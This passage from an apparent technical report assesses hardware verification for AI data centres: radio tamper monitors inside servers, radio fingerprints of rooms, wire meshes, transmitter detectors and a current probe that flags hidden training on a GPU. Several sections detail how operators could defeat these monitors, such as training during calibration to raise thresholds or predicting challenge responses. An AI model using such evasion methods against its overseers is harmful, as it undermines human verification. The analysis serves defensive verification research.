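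X-rays can reveal some of what electrical measurements miss, including components between the layers of a board. Harrison and colleagues argue that designers should rely first on cryptography wherever both ends of a connection can support it. If a wire carries properly encrypted and authenticated data, even a tiny implant cannot read the data or change it unnoticed. The memory attacks show why the encryption must be done properly, since the processors encrypted their data but produced repeating patterns. Power controls and simple logic circuits cannot use cryptography, so they still need physical checks.

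An operator can also remove the implant before the inspection, and the board may then be close enough to the reference to pass. Zhu and colleagues exclude attackers who undo their changes. Unannounced checks would make removal harder, but they come too late if the implant has already copied a key.

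## Radio monitoring of the inside of a server

A monitor that runs continuously inside a server could detect an intruder opening the case or adding a part, and erase the server's keys before anyone copied them. Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, built such a monitor from two antennas and tested it for ten days in a running server. This seems to be the closest any published experiment has come to a controlled test of radio tamper detection on a data-centre machine.

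### Two antennas in a metal case

One antenna sends a radio signal and the other receives it. The metal case reflects radio waves well, so the signal bounces off walls, circuit boards and heat sinks and reaches the receiver along many paths. The copies arrive at different times, so they reinforce one another at some frequencies and partly cancel at others. The received strength across many frequencies is called the channel response. It depends on the position of every object the waves reach, so pushing a metal needle into the case changes it.

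Staat and colleagues measured 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 GHz with a vector network analyser, the kind of instrument used on circuit boards in the previous section. Each sweep took about 250 ms, and they averaged ten at a time. They recorded a reference with nothing inserted, then compared later responses with it. If the received strength at one frequency was *a* in the reference and is *b* now, the distance at that frequency is

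*d* = (*a* − *b*)² ÷ (*a*² + *b*²).

The distance is 0 if the two strengths are equal and approaches 1 if they are very different. A 10% increase gives about 0.005, and a doubling gives 0.2. The monitor averages the distance over all frequencies and raises an alarm if the mean exceeds a threshold. Dividing by *a*² + *b*² keeps strong frequencies from dominating the mean.

In the proposed design, an alarm makes the server delete its secret data. The monitor needs a battery because an intruder could otherwise tamper with it during a power cut. Staat and colleagues would treat any complete loss of power as tampering.

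### Needles in an empty box

The researchers used needles to imitate an attacker's probe. A robot lowered them through pre-drilled holes in the lid, so every test was repeatable.

The first enclosure was an empty aluminium box measuring 60 × 31 × 11 cm. A 0.3 mm needle had little effect until it was about 10 mm deep. Beyond that, the distance grew roughly in proportion to the depth. Thicker needles were easier to detect, but even a 0.1 mm needle, about as thick as a hair, was detectable at a depth of 16 mm. The thickness test used only 21 holes along the line between the antennas, where coverage is usually good. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Radio waves for the detection of hardware tampering* acknowledges that the monitor did not detect the thinnest needle in every position.

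The layer under the lid is insensitive because the radio field is weak within roughly a quarter of a wavelength of a metal wall. That distance is about 37 mm at 2 GHz and 8 mm at 9 GHz.

An empty box also makes detection easier because the waves bounce around for a long time before they fade, so a needle can disturb many of their paths. Adding a computer mainboard, or in another test a sheet of radio-absorbing material, reduced the effect of a 0.3 mm needle pushed in 45 mm, although the needle was still detectable at every position with the absorber in place. In a real server, the signal faded about as fast as it did with the absorber.

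### Ten days in a running server

The server was a Dell PowerEdge 2850, a rack-mounted machine 9 cm high with two processors and 4 GB of memory. Only 170 of the 636 holes in its lid had enough open space beneath them for a needle. With the fans off, a 1 mm needle at a depth of 40 mm clearly changed the response in most of the case, but had little effect in an area that internal parts shielded from the antennas. The researchers limited the remaining tests to 117 holes in the area that the antennas covered well.

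Fans and heat changed the response too. It jumped when the researchers connected the power, which started the power supply's fans, and again when the server booted and the main fans started. During the ten-day test, they switched the processors between idle and full load on a cycle of about three hours. The processor temperature varied by more than 20 °C, and the distance from the reference rose and fell with the load.

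To reduce this effect, they recorded 300 responses at random loads before the test and discarded the 30% of frequencies that varied most. This step requires no examples of tampering, so a verifier could do it on each server without inserting needles.

With the threshold set so that no untampered measurement raised an alarm, the monitor detected the needle at 114 to 116 of the 117 positions (97% to 99%), with the number changing slightly as the measurements drifted. Staat and colleagues also tried a pair of off-the-shelf ultra-wideband radios, which send very short pulses and cost less than $5 each. These detected the needle at 90 to 108 positions (77% to 92%) and took 700 ms per measurement.

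The university's press release says a 0.3 mm needle was detected at a depth of 1 cm in a running computer, but the paper reports that result for the empty box. The needle in the running server was more than three times as thick and was inserted four times as deep.

As in the circuit-board tests, the researchers chose the threshold to fit their results. Even if they had fixed it in advance, ten days without a false alarm on one server would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of 0.3 a day. At that rate, 10,000 servers would produce 3,000 false alarms a day.

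Some positions were also harder to monitor than others throughout the test, so the missed needles were not random. An operator with thousands of servers of one model could open a spare and look for its weak spots, though the experiment does not show whether another unit would have them in the same places.

### A surface that changes the reflections

In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) added a panel of 64 small reflectors to a desktop computer. Each reflector has two states, whose reflections differ by half a wave cycle. The panel therefore has 2⁶⁴ settings, about 18 billion billion, and changing the setting changes the channel response.

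One purpose of the panel was to narrow the range of frequencies the monitor needs. The original method spreads its signal over 7 GHz, which may break spectrum rules or interfere with other equipment. In the desktop computer, a sweep this wide detected a 0.3 mm needle at a depth of 20 mm in all 250 positions tested. A 20 MHz band missed the needle in 77% of those positions, because the frequencies a needle disturbs depend on where it is.

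The share of needles missed depended heavily on the panel's setting, ranging from 36% to 70% across 50 random settings at the same centre frequency. To find a good setting without inserting any needles, Shaygan Tabar and colleagues used an algorithm that searches for the setting that gives the weakest received signal. It tries a set of settings, estimates which state of each reflector tends to weaken the signal, and generates new settings that favour those states.

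A weak signal is useful because it occurs when many paths nearly cancel, so a small change in one path changes the total by a large fraction. Suppose two paths have strengths of 1.00 and 0.99 and arrive in opposite phase, leaving 0.01. If a needle reduces the second to 0.98, the received signal doubles. If the two had arrived in phase, the same needle would have changed the total by only 0.5%. The settings the algorithm found missed fewer needles than most of the random ones.

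The researchers also used the panel to make the monitor less sensitive to a fan. This time the algorithm searched for a setting that kept the response steady over 20 measurements while the fan was running. The table shows the results for a 20 MHz band, and the random rows are averages over 50 settings.

| Panel setting | Fan during test | Threshold chosen with fan | Needles missed | False-alarm rate |
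|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Off | Off | 23.8% | 0% |
| Random | On | Off | 6.9% | 83.4% |
| Random | On | On | 77.0% | 0% |
| Optimised | Off | Off | 24.8% | 0% |
| Optimised | On | Off | 20.0% | 2.4% |
| Optimised | On | On | 22.8% | 0% |

The optimised setting reduced the share of missed needles from 77% to 23% with the fan running and no false alarms. The monitor missed about the same share with the fan off, so the panel removed nearly all of the fan's effect. However, the monitor still missed almost a quarter of the needles, and the test computer had one moving fan. A false-alarm rate of 2.4% would also be far too high for a large cluster. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues have not yet published a test of the panel's long-term stability.

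The panel can also make it harder to hide an intrusion with a false signal. An attacker with a replica of the computer could measure how an intrusion changes the response, then transmit a signal that cancels the change. The researchers simulated this attack from their measurements and assumed, in the attacker's favour, that the false signal reached the receiver undistorted. When the attacker did not know the panel's setting and had to use an average correction, a monitor using a 320 MHz band missed fewer than 10% of the needles.

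This protection requires many possible settings, but optimisation selects a few good ones. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues suggested finding a large number of good settings and switching between them at random, but had not tried it.

### From a Dell server to an AI server

The detection rates apply only to the part of the server that the antennas covered well. If the monitor missed the needle at all 53 other usable holes, its 114 detections would be 67% of all 170 usable holes, rather than 97% of the 117 that were well covered. More antennas might cover some of the remaining holes.

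AI servers are often thinner than the Dell, which could make coverage worse. In a case one rack unit high, about 4.4 cm, every point is within 2.2 cm of the lid or the base. That is less than a quarter of a wavelength below about 3.4 GHz, so the lower part of the band might contribute little to coverage. Even in the Dell, Staat and colleagues expect poor coverage underneath the mainboard because the board sits close to the base. They think only a redesign would fix this.

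On the other hand, most implants are larger than a needle. To install one of the memory interposers described earlier, an operator would have to open the case, and removing the lid changed the response far more than a needle did. A monitor that stayed on throughout would probably raise an alarm. It is less clear what it would detect once the lid was back on, because the researchers did not add a part, close the server and measure again. They also tested only metal needles, and note that a probe made mostly of plastic might disturb the waves less.

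### Opening the case for a repair

A radio reference, like one for a memory bus, includes the effects of any implant already present when the verifier records it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for physical inspection of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. A verifier could inspect the server this way, then close the case and record the reference immediately.

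The next repair creates the same problem, because replacing a memory module changes the response whether or not the technician also adds an interposer. It is impractical to calculate what change to expect from the module alone. Staat and colleagues consider this complexity an advantage, because an attacker cannot work out how to rearrange the inside of the case to hide an intrusion. But it also prevents the verifier from using the new response to confirm that the technician did only the authorised repair.

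Somebody the verifier trusts would therefore have to watch the repair or inspect the server before recording a new reference. If each of 10,000 servers needed one repair a year and each repair took an hour to supervise, the supervision would occupy about six people full time. They would cost little compared with the servers, but the operator would have to let them in at short notice for as long as the cluster ran.

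Another option is to leave broken servers closed. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose secure enclosures for AI chips and suggest that a cluster could either allow regular maintenance or tolerate some failed hardware. If 3% of the working servers failed each year and nobody opened them for repair, the cluster would lose about 11% of its servers in four years. As a rough guide, they consider an added cost of 1% to 2% acceptable in typical cases, 5% where regulation requires it, and 20% with high-level support.

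Even in a server that nobody opens, ageing parts could slowly change the response, and ten days is a small part of a server's working life. The monitor could follow slow changes by updating its reference, but an intruder might exploit the updates. Suppose the threshold is 10 units and the monitor replaces its reference each day with the latest accepted measurement. A change of 9 units a day would never raise an alarm, but could add up to 90 units in ten days. The verifier could limit the total change by also comparing each measurement with the original reference, using a higher threshold. Staat and colleagues say that attacks on updated references need further study, and Shaygan Tabar and colleagues are investigating whether their panel could make updates secure.

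### Who controls the receiver

Staat and colleagues designed the monitor for an owner who trusts the server and worries about intruders. The monitor sends its alarm to the server it protects, which then deletes its secrets. In a cluster under inspection, the operator may be the one tampering with the hardware and could change the server's software to ignore the alarm.

The verifier would need a receiver with its own key and battery, inside the part of the case that it monitors. The receiver would sign its results and send them to the verifier, who would have to treat a missing report as an alarm. Both experiments kept the measuring equipment outside the case, so neither tested this arrangement. If the server had a reflecting panel, the verifier would also have to choose the panel's settings and keep them secret from the operator.

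The operator could still weaken the monitor without touching it, by installing fans that disturb the signal more or varying the cooling until false alarms became unmanageable, and then asking for a higher threshold. In the desktop test with random panel settings, raising the threshold enough to tolerate one fan increased the share of missed needles from 24% to 77%.

If the processor could erase its signing key, an alarm that triggered the erasure would address the attacks on attestation described earlier. TEE.fail took about 15 minutes to extract a key, while the radio monitor needs about 2.5 seconds for ten sweeps with the analyser, or 7 seconds with the cheap radios. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a similar response for AI chips in a sealed enclosure. Tampering would wipe the keys used to sign the chip's claims and could also permanently disable the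 chip.

False alarms would then be very expensive, since each could take a working server out of service. Petrie and Aarne argue that a verifier who only wants to check past use doesn't need this response, as long as tampering with many devices leaves evidence. A second sensor might also reduce false alarms. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests having several tamper sensors cross-check one another, so a verifier could, for example, require both a radio alarm and a lid switch to trigger before wiping a key. However, an intruder would then have to defeat only one of the two sensors to prevent the wipe.

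### Meshes and sensor dies

Manufacturers of high-security devices usually wrap the sensitive part in a mesh of fine wires. The older kind needs a battery because it continuously measures the wires' electrical resistance. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) studies a newer kind that needs no battery.

The envelope has two layers of 16 copper tracks, each 0.1 mm wide and 0.1 mm from the next. Small manufacturing differences give every envelope its own pattern of 128 capacitance differences, so it works as a physical unclonable function (PUF). The device measures the pattern and derives from it a key that decrypts its other keys. Drilling a 0.3 mm hole while the device is off cuts two tracks and changes the pattern, so the device should no longer be able to recover the key.

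Temperature is a problem here too. The capacitance differences have a standard deviation of about 30 femtofarads, and warming a related cover from 20 to 60 °C shifted some of its differences by up to about 20 femtofarads. Error correction has to remove the shifts caused by heat without also removing those caused by drilling. In a simulation of Garb and colleagues' code, an attacker who had drilled a hole still didn't know 100 bits of the secret, which is far too many to guess.

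A mesh can protect against much finer intrusions than the needle in the running server, and a complete wrap has no shaded areas. But a mesh is hard to extend to a whole machine. The outside of the Dell case has about 54 times the area of the 18.5 × 9 cm envelope, and a GPU server also needs openings for cables and cooling. A technician cannot open a mesh and reseal it. A verifier might therefore put a mesh around the radio receiver and its key, and use the radio to monitor the rest of the server.

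AMD plans to protect the chip itself. Its Versal TR series, announced on 12 November 2026, combines processors with configurable circuits. According to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, AMD bonds a second piece of silicon, or die, to the back of the main one. Sensors in this die detect physical attacks, and the chip will not start if someone has tampered with the die or removed it. The back needs protection because silicon is transparent to near-infrared light. An attacker can observe the transistors from that side or disturb them with a laser, according to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*.

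AMD expects to ship samples in the second half of 2027 and start production in the first half of 2028, so independent testing has not begun. AMD warns that "tamper-resistant" does not mean "tamper-proof" and that the protection covers only certain attacks. Versal TR chips are not GPUs or server processors, and TechRadar notes that the announcement does not change AMD's position on physical attacks against its server processors. A sensor die on those processors would probably not have detected the memory interposers, because the interposers were outside the chip.

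A verifier could add antennas to existing servers without waiting for new accelerators. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in protection would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace unprotected ones in the most advanced AI work, measured from when a manufacturer starts developing the protection.

Antennas, meshes and sensor dies all move with the hardware they protect. If an operator carried a closed server to another building with its monitor running on battery, the reflections inside the metal case could stay the same, unless the move shook something loose. A server that never had a monitor would raise no alarm in either building. To detect a missing or undeclared server by radio, a verifier would have to put antennas in the room, outside the cases.

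## Radio fingerprint of a whole room

Two antennas in a room can detect changes to its contents, much as antennas inside a server's case can detect a needle. Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues (2023) tested this in a steel container in *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments*, and added a procedure for a distant verifier who does not trust the room's owner. Their main application was stored nuclear warheads, which are kept in vaults hidden from satellites, and whose owners may refuse regular inspections or cameras. They mention data centres as another possible use but did not test one.

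### Twenty mirrors in a steel container

The container was 6 m long, 2.2 m wide and 2.1 m high, and held empty steel drums in place of warheads. The researchers put two antennas on opposite sides of a metal-covered cube, so that no signal could travel straight from one to the other. They mounted 20 small aluminium mirrors around the cube, each on a motor that could turn it to any of 200 positions. One antenna transmitted, and an analyser recorded how strongly the other received the signal at 100 frequencies between 3 and 9 GHz.

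A challenge is a list of 20 mirror positions, and the response is the list of 100 signal strengths. Setting the mirrors and measuring the response took about 0.4 seconds.

The procedure starts with a single visit. The verifier installs the equipment, seals the room, records the responses to a large set of random challenges, and leaves with the list, which must stay secret. From then on the verifier sends the operator one challenge at a time. The operator turns the mirrors to that setting, measures the response and returns it within an agreed short time. The verifier compares the answer *a* with the recorded response *b* by calculating

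*d*(*a*, *b*) = √((*a*₁ − *b*₁)² + (*a*₂ − *b*₂)² + … + (*a*₁₀₀ − *b*₁₀₀)²).

If the distance is small enough, the verifier accepts the answer and deletes that challenge from the list.

After the visit, the verifier does not have to trust the equipment, because an operator who tampers with the analyser or the connection still has to produce the right 100 numbers. This is a large advantage over the monitor inside a server.

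A correct answer is evidence that the room has not changed since the visit, but the verifier has to check separately what was in the room at that time. Radio waves at these frequencies do not pass through solid steel, so a sealed steel drum should give the same response whether it is full or empty.

### Four weeks and one millimetre

Tobisch and colleagues repeated some challenges over four weeks, leaving the room undisturbed between experiments, to see how much the responses drifted. Temperature and humidity had some effect, but responses to the same challenge stayed much closer together than responses to different challenges.

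To test sensitivity, the researchers moved one drum on a motorised table in steps that began at 0.25 mm, measuring 100 challenges at each step. After about 1 mm, the average distance from the original responses exceeded a threshold three standard deviations above the mean of the four-week variation. Because this is an average over many challenges, a single challenge might not reveal such a small move. A drum that stayed out of place would soon be tested again.

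The distance first peaked when the drum had moved about 7.5 mm, and that peak was as large as the distance when the researchers removed the drum entirely. The verifier therefore cannot use the distance to tell whether somebody bumped a drum or stole it.

A threshold of three standard deviations would also produce regular false alarms. If the variation followed a normal distribution, about 0.13% of honest answers would exceed it, or roughly two a day at one check a minute. A second challenge would filter out random errors, but not a lasting shift such as one caused by a warmer room.

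### Why each challenge works only once

Without the mirrors, the room would have a single fingerprint, which the operator could record and keep replaying. In Ruhr University Bochum's *Monitoring nuclear weapons stockpiles with radio waves*, Tobisch compares this to sticking a photo in front of a surveillance camera. Each setting of the mirrors gives the room a different fingerprint. The operator could still replay the answer to a past challenge, so the verifier never uses the same challenge twice.

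Measuring every distinct combination of mirror positions in advance would take the operator more than 10 billion years. The 20 mirrors have 200²⁰ (about 10⁴⁶) possible settings, but neighbouring positions give similar responses. The researchers found that a mirror has to turn by about 44° before the change is reliably detectable over the long term, which leaves about eight distinct positions per mirror. That still gives 8²⁰ (about 10¹⁸) combinations, each of which takes 0.4 seconds to measure.

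The verifier needs far fewer challenges. Tobisch and colleagues suggest issuing one perhaps every minute, so that the operator has no time to tamper with the room and restore it between checks. That uses 525,600 challenges a year, which would take about 2.4 days to record.

The verifier can make its recorded challenges last longer by mixing in fake queries, which use random settings for which it has no recorded response. The operator cannot tell which queries are real. If one in ten queries is real, the number of challenges needed for a year falls to 52,560, which take about six hours to record. An operator who removed an object for an hour would face 60 queries, and the chance that none of them is real is 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%.

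Keeping the mirror settings secret is a bigger constraint than recording time, because an operator who filmed the mirrors during the visit could later measure the responses to the same settings and store them. Four weeks of data are also weak evidence that a response recorded today will still match in two years. Any lasting change to the room, even a legitimate one, makes every remaining challenge on the list useless.

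### Predicting the response

An operator who could predict the room's radio responses could fake them without the room itself. Building an exact copy of the room would be difficult, and the verifier could make it harder by bringing in irregular objects, such as balls of crumpled aluminium foil, just before sealing the room.

A full simulation looks impractical because it would have to divide the container into cells about a hundredth of a wavelength across, which gives roughly a trillion unknowns to solve within a few seconds. Tobisch and colleagues estimate that this is about 1,000 times the size of the largest such calculations on supercomputers at the time. Ray tracing, which follows individual reflections, takes less computation but works poorly in a metal room where the waves bounce many times.

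Machine learning is a more serious threat, because the operator has the equipment and can measure the responses to random settings day and night. The researchers spent up to seven days collecting as many as 1.28 million challenge-response pairs, then trained several kinds of model to predict new responses. A neural network with eight hidden layers did best, but with 16 to 20 mirrors and about a million examples, its predictions were still too inaccurate to pass.

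The error fell steadily as they added data, however, and by extrapolating the trend they estimate that an operator would need about 3 million examples to defeat 16 mirrors and 11 million to defeat 20. Collecting them would take roughly two and eight weeks of continuous measurement, respectively. The estimate is cautious in one respect, because it treats the system as broken once the average prediction error falls below the alarm threshold, and an operator would need a lower error than that to pass every check. A better learning method could shorten the measurement time.

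If 20 mirrors are safe for only eight weeks, there is no use in recording more challenges than eight weeks of checks require. At one check a minute, that is 80,640 challenges, which take nine hours to record.

More mirrors would extend the period. The two estimates imply that the data needed grows roughly as the sixth power of the number of mirrors. On that trend, 40 mirrors would require about 600 million examples and eight years of measurement. The operator cannot speed this up by measuring in parallel, because there is only one room. But these figures are extrapolated from two estimates that are themselves extrapolations, so a verifier would want to test a 40-mirror system before relying on it.

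Keeping the settings secret would be another defence. *Physical Layer-Based Device Fingerprinting for Wireless Security* (2025), a survey, describes schemes in which the verifier changes the radio channel, for example with an electronically controlled reflecting surface. To pass, an attacker has to send a signal through that channel or know its current setting. But in the container, the operator has to know the setting to turn the mirrors. A verifier could hide it by controlling the mirrors and receiver from a sealed unit in the room, but would then depend on the kind of tamper-resistant equipment that Tobisch and colleagues managed without.

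### From a container to a server hall

Nobody seems to have published a test of this method in a working data centre, so this assessment is inference. Before relying on the method, a verifier would need evidence that the room's radio response stays stable while the servers run, that they can trace a change to one rack, and that new reference measurements after a repair do not depend on the operator's honesty.

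It is doubtful that the radio response would stay stable in a server hall, because almost nothing in the container moved. In a hall, fans spin, doors open, technicians walk about and cables shift. A person crossing the hall would probably change the response far more than moving a drum by 1 mm. Even the single fan in the desktop computer described earlier badly weakened detection unless the reflecting panel was optimised. A hall has thousands of fans, although most turn behind metal panels, which should reduce their effect.

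Checking only at night, when the hall is empty, would avoid disturbance from staff but give the operator all day to replace a server with a decoy. A decoy with an identical case in the same position might hardly change the night-time response, because the radio waves mostly reflect off the outside. The method is better at detecting the act of removing a server than at identifying what replaced it.

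Changes are also harder to detect in a larger room. A hall 30 m square and 4 m high has about 130 times the volume of the container, so any one object affects a smaller share of the reflections. The researchers' 1 mm result therefore does not carry over to a hall.

Tracing a change to one rack would be harder than detecting it. A single pair of antennas produces one distance, and in the container that distance could not distinguish a 7.5 mm shift from a missing drum. A recent experiment on people gives a rough idea of how much harder locating is. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers train AI to detect concealed handguns using Wi-Fi signals*, a system from the Swedish Defence Research Agency checked for handguns on up to four people moving around a small room. Its reports of a gun were correct 72.5% of the time on average, but only 53.8% when it also had to locate the gun on the person.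 It performed poorly in rooms with unfamiliar layouts.

Without knowing where a change occurred, the verifier cannot match it to a repair. If each of 10,000 servers needs one repair a year, technicians carry out about 27 a day, and each gives the operator an excuse for a changed response. An operator could swap one server during an authorised repair to another. Putting a pair of antennas in every row might narrow the search, but that would need testing.

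Repairs would also keep making the list of challenges obsolete. If the operator saved repairs for one day a week, the verifier would need 10,080 new challenges each time to run one check a minute for the following week. Recording them would take 67 minutes, with the hall kept still and someone from the verifier's side present. If the operator recorded them instead, it would know every future challenge and its answer. The verifier would also have to inspect the repairs before recording, as with the monitor inside a server.

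### A sealed module

The method would work much better in a small data centre inside a closed metal container, because nobody would walk through it and the verifier could be present whenever somebody opened it. Tobisch and colleagues similarly suggest preparing a dedicated storage container with unique features and then installing it wherever the owner chooses.

If a container held eight of the 72-GPU racks described earlier, it would have 144 servers, and a cluster of 10,000 servers would fill about 70 containers. Opening each container for repairs four times a year would take about 280 supervised visits a year. At the 3% annual failure rate assumed in the previous section, fewer than 1% of the servers would fail between visits. Twenty mirrors would not be enough, because they would give an estimated eight weeks of protection and the visits would be about 13 weeks apart.

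Heat could be a problem even with the door closed. Steel expands by about 0.012 mm per metre for each degree, so a 2 m rack grows by nearly 0.5 mm when it warms by 20 °C. That is half the drum movement detectable in the container, and every rack would expand this way whenever the workload increased. The verifier might record references at several temperatures, or have the operator bring the servers to a standard load before each check. Pausing the work every minute would lose a lot of computing time, so checks would probably have to be rarer, which would give the operator more time to make changes between them.

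As with the GPU race described earlier, a response takes too long for its timing to reveal whether the operator has moved the container. Moving it might shift something inside by a millimetre or interrupt the responses, but a verifier who cares about location would want a separate check.

### Listening for transmitters

Companies already sell another kind of radio monitoring for data centres, which only listens for devices that transmit, such as phones, Wi-Fi access points and Bluetooth gadgets. Bastille's *Wireless Airspace Cybersecurity for AI Data Centers* advertises one such system, and Bastille has announced that Oracle will deploy the system across its AI data centres. Neither the advertisement nor the announcement includes detection or false-alarm rates.

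There is little independent evidence of how well Bastille's system works. The US Department of Homeland Security obtained a portable version for further independent testing, according to iHLS, a security news site. Nextgov's *DHS tests tech to spot rogue wireless devices* (2020) also covered the evaluation, but there seem to be no published results and no independent test in a data centre. In Intelligence Community News' *Implications of the SECDEF Memo of June 30, 2023*, Bastille claims to be certified under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. Certification does not replace test results, because the scheme's requirements for Wi-Fi intrusion detection, in Common Criteria's *PP-Module for Wireless Intrusion Detection/Prevention System*, are only a minimal baseline.

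In the most comparable independent test, Russo and Shaffer (2015) hid phones in a Pennsylvania prison and had officers search for them with three kinds of detector (*Test and Evaluation of Hand-Held Cell Phone Detection Devices*). The table uses Russo's 2016 summary of the results, published in *Corrections Today*.

| Detector | What it responds to | Range | Phones detected | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
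| Radio receiver | Transmissions | 21–38 m | All, during a call | 0% |
| Non-linear junction detector | Semiconductors, even when switched off | Up to 18 cm | 94% | 28–33% |
| Ferromagnetic detector | Magnetic metals | 2.5–20 cm | 56% | 38–76% |

The radio receivers were very good at finding a phone during a call but could not detect one that was off. They usually detected a phone on standby, but its signals were too brief to locate it. A junction detector can find silent electronics at close range, but it also responded to a third of the permitted electronics in the cells. In a data centre, where every tray is full of semiconductors, it would respond almost everywhere.

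A hidden device that does not transmit can escape both a network scan and a radio receiver. In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with planting an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to AVNetwork's *A Security Breach at OpenAI*, the recorder was plugged into a USB port on the back of a television, and OpenAI says its security team found it by sweeping the room. The charge is unproven and the room was an office, but an undeclared server can also have no radio, because it can do all its work over cables.

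Even when a device transmits, recognising the particular unit is difficult. *SFPF* tries to detect replaced hardware from the polarisation of a device's signal (the direction in which its electric field oscillates) and how that polarisation varies with frequency and viewing angle. But *What Does an RF Fingerprint Identify?* (2026) warns that high accuracy in such tests can come from the antenna's position or the recording session rather than the device. A verifier who moved an antenna could therefore mistake a genuine transmitter for a substitute.

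A wired server still emits some radio energy by accident. *Cómo los hackers pueden infiltrarse en servidores de IA con una antena* (Piacente, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used an antenna to pick up emissions from running NVIDIA GPUs, usually from 1 m away and in some tests from 5 m. They inferred two basic features of the AI models on the GPUs with 97.6% and 94% accuracy, which fell to 90.1% and 85.7% through glass, wood or concrete. A receiver might therefore detect a GPU running in a room that should have none. In a hall with thousands of GPUs, the emissions would overlap, and nobody seems to have tried to detect one extra GPU among them.

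## A current probe on one GPU's supply

A current probe around one GPU's power cable measures almost only that GPU, whereas an antenna in a server hall picks up thousands at once. Kimpson used one to check whether a GPU was doing only the work its operator had declared. The check flagged nearly all the training that Kimpson hid among permitted work. But when Kimpson added a minute and a half of training to the recordings of permitted work, the check missed one kind of hidden training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

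### What the coil measures

The probe was a Rogowski coil, a loop of wire that closes around a cable. When the current in the cable changes, its magnetic field induces a voltage in the loop,

*V* = *M* × d*I*/d*t*,

where *I* is the current, *t* is time and *M* is a constant that depends on the coil. Electronics add up this voltage over time to recover the changes in current. A steady current induces no voltage. If the GPU's current rises from 40 to 45 amps and stays there, the coil registers the rise but not the new level.

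Kimpson put the coil around the auxiliary supply cable of one H200 NVL, a version of the H200 that plugs into a server's expansion slot, and sampled the signal about 200,000 times a second. The GPU also draws some current through the slot, which the coil did not measure.

Training and inference (running a finished model) produce different patterns of current. Each training step starts with a forward pass, in which the model processes some data. A backward pass then calculates how to change the model's parameters, and an optimiser update changes them. Inference needs only the forward pass. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that the optimiser update is the easiest part of training to recognise. It probably spends most of its time waiting for memory, so the current briefly dips.

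### Learning only the declared work

The declared work in Kimpson's test was prefill (reading a prompt), decode (generating the answer) and idling. Software cut the recordings into five-second windows and reduced each to 25 numbers, such as the share of the signal in each frequency band. None of these numbers depends on the overall size of the current.

An isolation forest then learned what declared windows look like. Each of its 500 trees picks one of the 25 numbers at random, splits the windows at a random value, and keeps splitting until each window is alone or the tree reaches its maximum depth. An unusual window tends to end up alone after only a few splits. Its score is

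*s* = 2^(−*h*/*c*),

where *h* is the average number of splits it needs and *c* is the number expected for a sample of that size, about 10.2 for the usual 256 windows. A window that needs 10.2 splits scores 0.5. The threshold was 0.629, so the check flagged windows that needed fewer than about seven.

The threshold comes from separate recordings of decode and idling, so the check needs no examples of training or of ways to hide it. In principle, this also makes evasion harder, because hidden work has to closely resemble the declared work, not just look unlike training.

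### 188 hidden episodes

The recordings cover 23.4 hours, and all the AI work used a small language model with 168 million parameters. Kimpson hid training in five ways: alternating it with inference, running it beside inference as a second process, giving it irregular timing (in two variants), and running it under a lower power limit. The check flagged every window in which training ran as a second process, and at least 99.9% of the training windows in each of the other groups.

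These detection rates come from recordings that Kimpson also used to develop the method. A separate test day gives better evidence about false alarms, which affected 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle ones. That day also included 188 complete episodes in which training alternated with inference, each lasting five seconds to four minutes. The continuous monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. In 47 of them, an alarm was already active when the episode began. Kimpson counted these as detected only if the monitor had flagged few windows between that run's episodes.

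The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but nearly all of that time was idle. The alarm came during idle, and if that rate is typical, 10,000 idle GPUs would produce about 1,200 false alarms an hour. The decode recordings produced no false alarms but lasted only 28.5 minutes, so at 95% confidence the rate could be as high as 6.3 an hour, or 63,000 an hour across 10,000 GPUs.

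The margin was also thin. The hardest case was a run in which training and inference shared the GPU freely. Its lowest score was 0.658, and slightly different calibration recordings could have raised the threshold to as much as 0.641.

The signal from the same work on the same GPU also varies between days. In a side experiment, Kimpson built references from about four minutes of a single decode run. On average, these references flagged 29% of the decode windows from other days, compared with 11% of the remaining windows from the same run. The main reference avoided this problem by including recordings from several days.

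A real operator might serve dozens of models under changing demand, and would have to declare and record each kind of work. Kimpson did not test how well the check works with a longer list, or whether it would detect the operator running a different model from the one declared. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* suggests that a check of this kind might identify the type of work but not the particular model. In that study, a one-class classifier fitted to power readings from training Llama models also accepted the training of Qwen models, another family, as similar.

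### Incomplete and corrupted references

The reference consists of the recordings used to fit the forest and those used to set the threshold. Mistakes in one set can cause very different failures from mistakes in the other.

If the verifier records decode but forgets to record idling, idle windows look unfamiliar and score high, so the monitor raises an alarm almost whenever the GPU is idle. Kimpson calls this a loud failure. It makes the monitor useless, but the verifier can see that something is wrong.

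Suppose idling is missing from the fit but included in the recordings that set the threshold. Idle windows still score high, so the threshold has to rise for 95% of the calibration windows to pass. Hidden training then passes too. This failure is easy to miss because the monitor raises no alarms on declared work.

An operator could deliberately cause a silent failure by training during the calibration recordings. Kimpson's calibration set had 340 windows, just over 28 minutes of current. Adding 18 windows of training, or 90 seconds, cut detection of the hardest hidden run from 100% to zero. The threshold is set so that 5% of calibration windows score above it, and 18 is about 5% of the new total of 358. The training windows score higher than nearly all the others, so they fill that 5% and the threshold rises to the level of their scores.

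If the recordings used to fit the forest include training, the forest learns to treat training as normal. The table compares these cases.

| Reference | Hidden training | Alarms on declared work | Test with openly run training |
|---|---|---|---|
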